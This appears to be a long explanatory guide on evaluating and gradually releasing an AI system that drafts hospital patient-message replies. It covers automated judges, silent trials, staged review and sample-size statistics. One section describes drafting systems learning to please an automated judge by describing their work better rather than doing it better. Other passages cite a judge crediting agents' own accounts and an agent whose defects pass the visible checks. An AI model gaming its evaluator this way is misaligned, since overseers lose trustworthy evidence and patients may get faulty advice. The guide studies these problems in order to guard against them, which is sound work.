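An average error also doesn't show whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares several AI graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average out of 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks had a slightly lower correlation, 0.69, but were only 10 points lower. The AI graders used a slightly different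 rubric and didn't see a report from running the students' code, which may explain some of the harshness. Opus could still be useful for ranking projects, but with the assistants' pass mark it would fail many students who deserved to pass.

### How a judge can agree 97% of the time and miss half the failures

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on analyzing microscope images from published biology studies. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read each agent's code, figures and reports and completed a yes-or-no checklist about how the agent had done the work. To check the judge, a cell biologist on the research team completed the same checklist for 20 attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts.

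The biologist and the judge both reached a verdict on 922 items and agreed on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. They agreed on 97% of the 221 items that the rubric classed as critical, such as whether the agent had preserved the raw data. But the biologist marked only 8 of those critical items as failed, and the judge caught 4 of them.

A judge that marked every critical item as a pass would have agreed with the biologist on 213 of 221 items, or 96%, so the real judge's 97% is almost no evidence that it can find critical failures. The published figures imply a recall of 50% and about three false alarms, which would make its precision 57% and its F1 about 0.53. With only eight failures, its true recall could be much higher or lower, and only one expert reviewed the items. If dangerous drafts were rare, a hospital would have the same problem, so it needs to plant enough of them in the held-out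 set to measure recall separately.

The judge was lenient on less serious items too. Overall, it passed 27% of the items that the biologist failed, and failed only 7% of those that the biologist passed. It did worst on items about the choice and use of tools, where it passed half of what the biologist failed. Pan and colleagues report that the judge tended to give credit for the agent's account of its choices. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the biologist about equally well, but Claude Opus 5 passed 33% of the items the biologist failed and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23%. A team that compared the models only by overall agreement could easily pick the most lenient one.

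The judge could also answer "unknown", which it did for 20% of items. The biologist could decide 163 of these and failed 41% of them, compared with 27% of the items the judge did decide. "Unknown" was therefore a useful warning, and if the hospital counted such answers as passes or left them out, it would miss some of the cases most worth reading.

An automated judge that matched the biologist's scores perfectly would still not have shown which analyses were correct. Pan and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of the original studies and found that the biologist's rubric scores had essentially no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). The five attempts with the worst results still received 0.74 to 0.82 out of 1 for their process. However closely a judge matches the experts, the team still has to validate the experts' standard, for instance by following up patients.

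### Systems that learn to please the judge

Once developers have a judge, they can train the drafting system by rewarding drafts that the judge passes. Critics object that the system will learn the judge's weaknesses along with the standard. BIABench suggests how this could happen. If a judge gives credit for a good description of the work, a system can raise its score by writing better descriptions without doing better work. Developers may also select for better descriptions without any training, if they try 50 prompts and keep the one with the highest score.

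Human evaluators, like automated judges, favour answers that look thorough, and a system trained on their ratings can learn to look thorough. But an automated judge can supply hundreds of thousands of verdicts, which gives a system many more chances to find a weakness than a panel of clinicians would.

Another option is to train with one judge and use a second to decide whether to release, preferably one from a different company, whose verdicts never reach the developers' training process. This is cheap and worth doing, but it helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes, and models that learned from similar text may share many.

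Experts' blind scores are a better check. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 95% during training. If clinicians who don't know which version wrote each draft also pass more of the new ones, the drafts have improved. If the clinicians' pass rate stays at 80%, the system has only learned to pass the judge. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use a judge's score as evidence for release after developers have trained on it, but it doesn't rule out that training.

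### What to leave to the judge

Once ordinary code has handled the exact checks, the automated judge can assess a criterion alone if experts agree about it, the judge has all the information it needs, and it has caught nearly all the failures in a held-out set with many failures. The criterion "The instruction to call an ambulance comes first" could meet these conditions. "The reply asks about anything important that the patient left out" probably won't for some time, because it requires the judge to notice what is missing.

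The judge can have more freedom to reject drafts than to approve them, because after a wrong rejection the clinician writes the reply from scratch, as before, while a wrongly approved draft goes to the patient if nobody else reads it. A hospital could therefore let a judge discard bad drafts long before it lets the judge's approval replace a clinician's.

A person should decide when:

- the judge answers "unknown", or gives different verdicts on the same draft;
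- the criterion is one on which clinicians themselves disagree;
- the message is of a kind that was rare or missing in the held-out set;
- a missed fault could seriously harm the patient.

A draft with an invented test result should also go to a clinician, even if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a legal test in which work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important invented claim.

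Experts should retest the judge whenever its model, its instructions or the standard changes. They should also retest it when the drafting system changes, because a new system may make new kinds of mistakes. The hospital should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the judge's model, because otherwise the model may change without the hospital knowing.

Between changes, experts should regularly score a random sample of drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts. There is little evidence for any particular interval, but a busy portal could reasonably start with weekly checks and move to monthly ones after several good results. Most of the sample should come from drafts the judge passed, since those contain the missed faults. In BIABench, the biologist failed about one in ten of the items the judge passed, so a modest sample would have exposed the judge's leniency. For critical items, the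 rate was only about one in 50, so experts would have had to read many passes to find a few misses. Planting faults is a more efficient way to keep testing for misses on critical items.

Each round of checking also produces newly labelled drafts. The team should add some of them to the held-out set and remove older ones, because engineers who adjust the judge after every test gradually fit it to the drafts in that set.

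## Which stages come between the first test and unsupervised use?

The hospital team now has reviewers, a written standard and perhaps an automated judge, but no draft has reached a patient yet. The team can work up to that in stages. The system's mistakes can do more harm at each stage, but the team also learns something it couldn't have learned at the stage before.

| Stage | What happens to a draft | Harm that remains possible | Experts' time |
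|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Nobody sends it, because a clinician answered the message long ago. | None to patients, if the records stay private | Scoring a fixed batch |
| Silent trial | Nobody treating the patient sees it. | A useful warning goes unread. | Scoring drafts and finding out what happened to patients |
| Pre-release review | A clinician reads it, edits it and sends it. | The clinician misses a fault or adds one. | Every draft, while the patient waits |
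| Retrospective review | The patient gets it, and a clinician reads it later. | A fault does damage until someone corrects it. | Every draft, but in batches |
| Sampling review | The patient gets it, and usually no clinician reads it. | Most faults go uncorrected. | A share of the drafts |

The exit criteria need to be specific, because people who have waited months for a launch can find almost any result encouraging. Each should set out how many drafts experts must score and what kinds, which faults are never acceptable, and who confirms that the system has passed.

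### Past cases

A test on past cases takes little effort to run, so developers can repeat it after every change. The team can include many dangerous messages that rarely turn up in live use, and it often knows what happened to the patient in each case. The exit criterion can therefore be strict. The team might require no dangerous faults in the AI's replies to the collected emergencies and, for each kind of message, a pass rate on held-out messages at least as high as that of clinicians' own replies.

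A model that does well on old data can still fail on new patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On past images kept out of training, the model scored 0.90 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the problem above one who doesn't. The team then ran it silently on new patients, 523 kidneys in all. It flagged every kidney as needing surgery and scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

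The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model this information barely helped. The main cause of the low score was that the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the score rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. More testing on the old images would not have revealed the problem. A drafting system could fail in a similar way if the test messages came from a clean export while the live portal cuts off long messages or omits the medication list.

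### Silent trials

Silent trials can be large. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one in which researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months. They hid its predictions of each patient's length of stay from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays.

Predictions of length of stay are easy to check because the records eventually show the right answer. For a drafted reply, someone has to compare it with what the clinician actually sent, then check whether the patient later needed urgent care. Many silent trials omit this kind of checking. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as precision and recall, but far fewer checked the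 outputs against what was clinically true on the ward.

No formal guidelines exist for these trials, according to the review. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. The CANAIRI project is preparing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to be mandatory.

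Running a tool silently can also keep urgent warnings from clinicians. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the company's AI tool. The tool was running silently and had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether the alerts would have saved the patient. But before a silent trial starts, a hospital should decide whether someone outside the treating team will watch for emergencies. It should also accept that acting on those emergencies makes the trial slightly less silent.

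To leave this stage, the system should do about as well on live messages as on past ones for every main group of patients, and the team should be able to explain any large drop. Drafts also have to arrive quickly enough to be useful. The team can't learn from this trial what clinicians will do with the drafts.

### Pre-release review

Google has tested review before release with AMIE, its conversational system for medical diagnosis. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 60 scenarios. A version of AMIE, instructed not to give individual medical advice, asked about their symptoms. It then wrote a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and next steps, which a physician could edit and approve, or replace with a request for a follow-up consultation.

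The reviewing physicians approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnosis in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent physicians approved of the final decision in only half the cases. Their most common objection was to how the reviewer had edited the notes. The reviewers may do better in their own clinics, since they were working with fictional patients and an unfamiliar process, but a physician's approval of an AI's draft is still weaker evidence of quality than it sounds.

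The review also came too late in 6 of the 60 conversations, where the AI gave individual advice during the chat, before any physician had read anything. Reviewing the final message can't undo that advice, so a team has to check everything the patient sees.

Reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but it still took more than half as long.

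For a live conversation, a physician can watch instead of approving each sentence. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with the diagnostic AI, AMIE, before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop a chat, but the supervising physicians interjected three times, once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as upcoming.

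This study also tested two functions at different stages. Patients saw AMIE's possible diagnoses, but the researchers kept its full management plans hidden and had other physicians score them later. The plans were about as appropriate and safe as those of the patients' own doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective. A hospital could likewise let clinicians use a system's drafted replies while hiding its suggestions about which tests to order.

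The decision to end pre-release review should depend on the quality of the unedited drafts, because edited replies also reflect the clinicians' skill. A second group of experts can score a sample of unedited drafts, and the reviewing clinicians should still be catching planted errors. The team must also confirm that the review takes place. In the Boston study, doctors reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit.

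### Penda Health's AI Consult

A team can learn a lot once busy clinicians start using a system, as Penda did with its tool, AI Consult. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and responds with green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician still decides, so a person reviews any advice before it affects the patient.

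*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it for the others without showing them the alerts. During the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left problems unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't. This was partly because the tool had become slow with so many people using it at once, and because some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine.

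Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, against 40% in the group without the tool. Independent physicians then rated a sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

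These results have limitations. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians who rated the visits agreed only modestly (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). They also based their ratings on written notes, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller notes.

A later randomised trial at Penda tested directly whether patients got better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

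The tool probably improved what clinicians wrote and may have improved some decisions, but nobody has shown that it made patients healthier. Many illnesses in primary care clear up anyway, which makes a benefit hard to detect. For AI that helps choose heart drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a randomised trial after early clinical use and before long-term surveillance.

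### Retrospective review

When the hospital starts sending drafts unedited, it learns how patients respond to the AI's own words and whether clinicians' small edits had been preventing misunderstandings.

The longer the delay before review, the more harm a fault can do. If a draft wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, a check at the end of the week may come too late. Brodeur and colleagues describe a chatbot from Alan Health for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. That limits the damage but requires physicians to be available all day. A hospital could allow a longer delay for messages about appointment times, where mistakes are easy to correct.

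Reading every reply after it is sent takes about as many hours as reading it beforehand. This stage reduces waiting time and interruptions instead, so it makes most sense as a short stage before sampling. Before moving on, the team should have read every reply for an agreed period, found no dangerous fault, and corrected lesser ones within the time limit. It should also have practised reaching a patient who has received bad advice, since the patient may not read a correction left in the portal.

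### Sampling review

Sampling is the first stage that saves experts a lot of time. It takes little enough of their time to continue for years, so it can reveal slow changes, such as a new drug that the system has no information about. But it will miss most individual faults, and a rare fault may not appear in the sample for months.

Penda's experience suggests combining random samples with a closer look at risky outputs. Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the version and the kind of output both differed. But bad advice could do the most damage in serious alerts, and a random audit may include few of them.

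Meeting an exit criterion here should reduce the share of replies that experts read, but not to zero. "Unsupervised" can reasonably mean that no clinician reads a typical reply, while the hospital still samples some. There is little research on how to do this well. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 suitable studies of clinical AI after development, few of which monitored systems in live use. They concluded that monitoring is more useful when it is linked to a way of correcting the problems it finds.

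### Controls for every stage

Starting with a narrow range of patients and problems makes every stage safer. The Boston study accepted only adults who were already patients at the practice, had a single complaint and did not need emergency care. It excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Even so, two people were found during the chat to have an excluded problem, because the reason recorded for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A hospital therefore has to check what the patient writes as well as the label on the message.

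Some cases should go to a person however well the system performs. For the hospital, these might include chest pain, thoughts of suicide, and any message the system can't match to the right patient's record. Clinicians can remove a category from this list only after the system has passed the earlier stages on messages of that kind.

Good logs let people work out what went wrong. An infant with low oxygen died after a visit in the first month of Penda's rollout, although AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the tool didn't yet record acknowledgements and sometimes failed to display alerts. The hospital should record the message, the information the system retrieved, the draft, the versions of the model and its instructions, and who read or changed the draft.

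People need an easy way to report harm, because logs alone don't reveal it. Any employee at Penda can file a safety report, and the company reviewed 12 during its ten-week study. The tool's advice hadn't created a new danger in any of them, but in three it had failed to suggest a safer course. A hospital should let patients report problems too. It shouldn't treat a lack of reports as proof of safety, since a patient may never connect a bad outcome with a message.

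The team also needs conditions for moving back a stage. One serious injury plausibly linked to a draft could be enough, as could a rise in faults above an agreed limit or reviewers missing too many planted errors. Moving back requires people who can do the extra checking. A hospital that has moved all its reviewers to other work can't return to pre-release review, so it has to switch the system off instead.

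A planned pause is also useful. The Boston researchers stopped recruiting after ten patients until they had read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked. They found nothing to change, but a fault caught at that point would have affected ten patients instead of 100.

### Borrowing from medical training

Hospitals already reduce supervision gradually for trainee doctors. An *entrustable professional activity* is a defined piece of work, such as taking a patient's history, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown they can do it. *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training* describes a German logbook for medical students. The logbook's levels run from supervised work, to work with only distant supervision, to supervising juniors.

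*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* proposes treating AI the same way, one task at a time. This makes more sense than asking whether a system is "as good as a doctor". Doctors in the Boston study compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, while the physicians supervising its chats called it resident-level, several years further on. A hospital could not tell from either rank whether AMIE can safely answer a question about a missed dose.

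Trust in a trainee also depends on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making* gives the example of a student taking a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might be content to hear about it afterwards, but might want to be in the room if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. The hospital could likewise let its system answer questions about opening hours unsupervised but still have clinicians check every reply about symptoms.

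The comparison with a human trainee is inexact in three ways. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* points out that trainees need independence to learn. This gives a supervisor a reason to accept some risk, but a language model doesn't normally improve because people have stopped checking it. A trainee who handles difficult cases well can usually handle the easy ones, but a model may do well on an exam and then fail on a local protocol. A fault in a model can also affect every similar message on the same day, whereas a trainee sees a limited number of patients.

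Supervisors often make these decisions about trainees informally and under pressure from a busy service. Doing the same with AI would be dangerous, because a shortage of clinicians is often why the hospital wanted the system. The hospital should use the same task-by-task approach but rely on written exit criteria instead of a supervisor's growing confidence.

### When the system changes

Unlike a trainee, an AI system can also change overnight, because its supplier can replace the underlying model. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality and may have been right. But the 100 conversations without a safety stop include only about 50 with each model, so they are weaker evidence about either one.

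How much evidence survives depends on the change:

| Change | What becomes doubtful | Where to resume |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system's instructions | Any behaviour the wording might affect, including by accident | Past cases, then a brief return to pre-release review |
| New model version | The measured fault rates and the automated judge's accuracy on the new drafts | Past cases, then a silent trial beside the old version |
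| New user group, such as parents writing about children | Whether the standard and the past cases cover their needs | Past cases and a silent trial for that group only |
| New task, such as ordering tests | Nearly everything except the logs and reporting system | The beginning, with a new standard |

Repeating every stage after every small edit would be so slow that a team might put off useful fixes, including safety fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices avoid this problem with a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, although other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

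According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The guidance is not legally binding and concerns medical devices, but a hospital can use the same three-part structure for any AI system.

For the drafting system, the plan might allow developers to update the list of local clinics or shorten greetings if the updated system passes the past-case test. It might allow a new model version after a two-week silent trial, provided the old version stays in use during the trial and can be restored afterwards. Answering children's messages would fall outside the plan and need a new decision under the release policy. The team should agree on these rules before anyone has an update to defend.

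A hospital still needs to run its own tests even when a regulator has approved the plan. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

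## How many reviewed cases justify how much trust?

Suppose clinicians have read 250 of the system's live drafts and failed none. Somebody proposes making this the exit criterion, the point at which the hospital stops reading every reply before it goes out. Whether 250 is enough depends on the failure rate the hospital can accept. A system that fails on average once in 200 drafts has a 29% chance of producing 250 clean ones in a row.

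### The rule of three

If each draft fails with probability p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of no failures in n drafts is (1 − p)^n. For 250 drafts, that chance is 29% at a failure rate of 0.5%, 8% at a rate of 1%, and 0.6% at a rate of 2%. Statisticians usually stop blaming luck when the chance falls below 5%, so the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run is the one that satisfies:

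> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 250 clean drafts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

Surgeons have used the rule to temper claims of complication-free operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, it overstates the bound.

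The bound is a worst case, and the most likely rate is lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate. In one example, a hospital sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients after changing its sepsis care, when the national rate is 1 in 100. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 6%, but their formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. That conclusion seems too generous, because a hospital still at the national rate would see no such deaths among 50 patients 61% of the time.

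*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) makes the related objection that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends combining the data with what people already know. A team with a new capability usually knows little beforehand, so the bound is a safer basis for release. A best estimate is useful for planning how many staff will be needed to handle corrections.

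### When some drafts fail

If 5 of 250 drafts fail, the observed rate is 2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.6%. If the true rate were above that range, the chance of seeing 5 or fewer failures would be less than 2.5%, as would the chance of seeing 5 or more if the true rate were below it. The hospital's system could fail as rarely as once in 150 drafts or as often as once in 22.

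A small test can support a modest claim, but showing that a system is almost never wrong takes far more cases. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes an AI system that estimates free space on cargo decks. Its stakeholders required at least 70% accuracy and tested it on 42 images. If the images are representative, 35 correct answers are enough to show with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 70%.

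### Testing the pass rule

Suppose the exit criterion is "over 98% agreement with a clinician in 250 cases", a threshold that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes for AI prescription renewals. Since 98% of 250 is 245, the system must agree with the clinician in at least 246 cases, which allows at most four disagreements.

This rule requires an *observed* agreement rate over 98%, which a system with a lower true rate can reach by luck. To show with 95% confidence that true disagreement is below 2%, the team could allow only one disagreement in 250 reviewed cases. The table gives each system's chance of passing.

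| True agreement | At most 4 disagreements | At most 1 disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 97% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 98% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 89% | 29% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 64% |

The looser rule rarely passes a system with 95% agreement, but it passes one with 97% agreement about one time in eight. The stricter rule rarely passes a bad system, but about 71% of the time it fails a system with 99% agreement, which has only half the disagreement allowed.

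A rule requiring over 99% agreement in 1,000 cases behaves similarly. It allows nine disagreements, and a system with true agreement of exactly 99% passes 46% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below 1%, the team could allow at most four disagreements, and then even a system with true agreement of 99.5% would fail more than half the time.

Manufacturers face the same choice when they inspect a sample of bolts to decide whether to accept the whole batch, a practice called *acceptance sampling*. They call the chance of rejecting a good batch the *producer's risk* and the chance of accepting a bad one the *consumer's risk*. The *operating characteristic* gives the chance of acceptance at each level of quality, as the table above does. *Optimal Accelerated Life Testing Sampling Plan Design* (2026) applies the method to product lifetimes and looks for a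 plan that keeps both risks within set limits.

Suppose a hospital wants a system that agrees with reviewers on 99.5% of cases to pass at least 95% of the time, and one that agrees on 98% to pass no more than 10% of the time. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) uses the same 10% limit on consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad system. The hospital could meet both targets by reviewing 470 cases and allowing up to five disagreements. The good system would then pass about 97% of the time and the bad one about 9%. If the team can't review that many cases, it has to accept a higher risk of rejecting the good system or passing the bad one.

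The analogy with bolts fails after acceptance because a batch of bolts stays the same, whereas the hospital is accepting drafts that don't exist yet, and both the system and the incoming patients may change.

### Looking at the results early

People waiting for a launch will want to check the results before all 250 cases are in. Suppose they check after every 50 cases and launch the first time agreement is over 98%. A system with true agreement of 97% has a 22% chance of passing the first check, because it must agree on all 50 cases. Its chance of passing at least one of the five checks is 36%, compared with 13% with a single check after all 250 cases.

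A team also inflates its result if it fixes the system after each failure, removes that failure from the count and carries on. The count should start again after any fix that could change other drafts.

A *sequential test* allows early looks because it fixes the stopping points in advance. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possibilities, such as a true disagreement rate of 1% or 3%. Each disagreement is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies a running score by 3. Each agreement multiplies the score by 0.97/0.99, which lowers it slightly. The system passes when the score falls to 1/19 and fails when it reaches 19, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%.

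A system with no disagreements passes after 145 cases, and each disagreement adds about 55 cases to that requirement. It fails if three disagreements occur within the first 20 cases. Very good and very bad systems therefore need fewer reviews, but one whose disagreement rate falls between the two rates can keep the test going for a long time, so the team should also set a maximum number of cases.

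### Cases that repeat one another

All these calculations assume independent cases. If the 250 drafts include ten replies to the same patient about the same rash, the system will probably get most of those ten right or most of them wrong.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this:

> effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

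Here m is the average number of related cases in a group and ρ is how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a modest ρ of 0.1, 250 drafts are worth about 132 independent ones, and a clean run gives an upper bound near 2.3% instead of 1.2%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the effect is large.)

For the same reason, generating several answers to the same message adds less information than it seems to. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing AI evaluations, reports that margins of error can more than triple once the analysis accounts for repeated answers. Tripling the margin is equivalent to reviewing a ninth as many cases. The hospital can largely avoid the problem by taking one message from each patient and drafting one reply to it.

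### Small groups and a different mix

An overall rate can also hide how little evidence there is for a particular group of patients. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters scored 360 safety cases from several AI models and found 13 failures, or 3.6%, with an interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. One of the models, Claude, failed 3 of its 90 cases, which is almost the same rate but has a wider interval of 0.7% to 9.4%. If the hospital's 250 drafts are divided equally among 25 kinds of message, each kind has ten, and ten clean drafts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

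The mix of cases also matters. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked the first kind nine times in ten would get right answers 87% of the time, compared with 73% for a user who asked both kinds equally often.

So the 250 cases should be a random sample of the messages the system will receive. The difficult cases the team collected to find faults should not count toward them. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Searching for faults shows developers what to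 fix, but the number they find is a poor guide to how often patients will encounter one.

### Failures that reviewers miss

"No failures in 250 cases" means that reviewers noticed none. If they catch only 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.2% to 2%.

Reviewers may catch fewer failures than that. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python work with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without failing the visible checks. Participants left 43 of the 71 defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Clinicians who missed failures at the same rate as the whole group could review 250 drafts and find none, even if 3% of the drafts were failures. Time was a better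 warning sign than confidence, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading drafts is a different task, but if the effect carries over, reviewers will miss a larger share of the AI's errors as it improves. A catch rate measured on a batch with many planted errors would then overstate the share reviewers catch in ordinary work.

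Planting errors throughout the work may help reviewers catch rare errors, as well as measure how often they miss them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding trials with known targets, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. This is another reason to plant errors like the ones reviewers most need to catch.

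Replacing human reviewers with an automated judge can greatly change how many cases are found to have errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If errors were allowed in at most 10% of notes, the system would pass the clinicians' review but fail the automated one.

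It is possible to correct for a judge's known mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on real failures into a limit on how many outputs the judge flags:

> share flagged at the limit = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × failure limit

The hospital's judge had a recall of 75% and wrongly flagged 10 of 180 good drafts, a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. If 2% of drafts were failures, the most allowed, it would flag 6.9% of all drafts. Feng and colleagues set the threshold lower than this to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With 10,000 judged drafts, the threshold is about 4.1%. That is below the judge's false-alarm rate, so even a flawless system would normally fail the test.

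Judging another 10,000 drafts would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having measured false alarms on only 180 good drafts. To reduce it, experts would have to label more good drafts.

### Separate limits for serious faults

A single limit of 2% would accept a system that fails 1% of the time, even if the system told a patient to stop taking a blood thinner every time it failed. The hospital therefore needs a separate limit for each level of harm. This table shows how many cases the hospital would need to review, without finding a failure at that level, to support each limit with 95% confidence.

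| Kind of fault | Limit | Clean cases needed | Reading time at 4.5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy tone | 5% | 59 | 4 hours |
| Incomplete advice | 1% | 299 | 22 hours |
| Advice that could injure | 0.1% | 2,995 | 225 hours |
| Advice that could kill | 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,247 hours |

The same drafts can count towards every row, so the strictest limit determines how much review is needed. The last row would take one reviewer more than a year of full-time work, and the result would hold only if the reviewer missed nothing.

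Aviation regulators set limits by severity too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Regulators therefore also control how developers write the software and require them to document every step.

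A hospital can similarly handle its rarest and worst faults by sending every message about blood thinners to a clinician, so that the limit no longer depends on the AI.

### What a monthly sample can detect

Suppose the system has reached sampling review. It answers 1,000 messages a month, experts read a random 10%, and one reply in 1,000 contains a serious error. The chance that a month's sample of 100 includes such an error is 1 − 0.999^100, or slightly under 10%. The hospital would have an even chance of finding one within about seven months and a 95% chance within two and a half years. In the first year, patients would receive about 12 serious errors, and there would be a 30% chance that the experts saw none of them.

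The sample is much better at detecting a large rise in serious errors. If they rose to one in 100, the first month's sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one such error.

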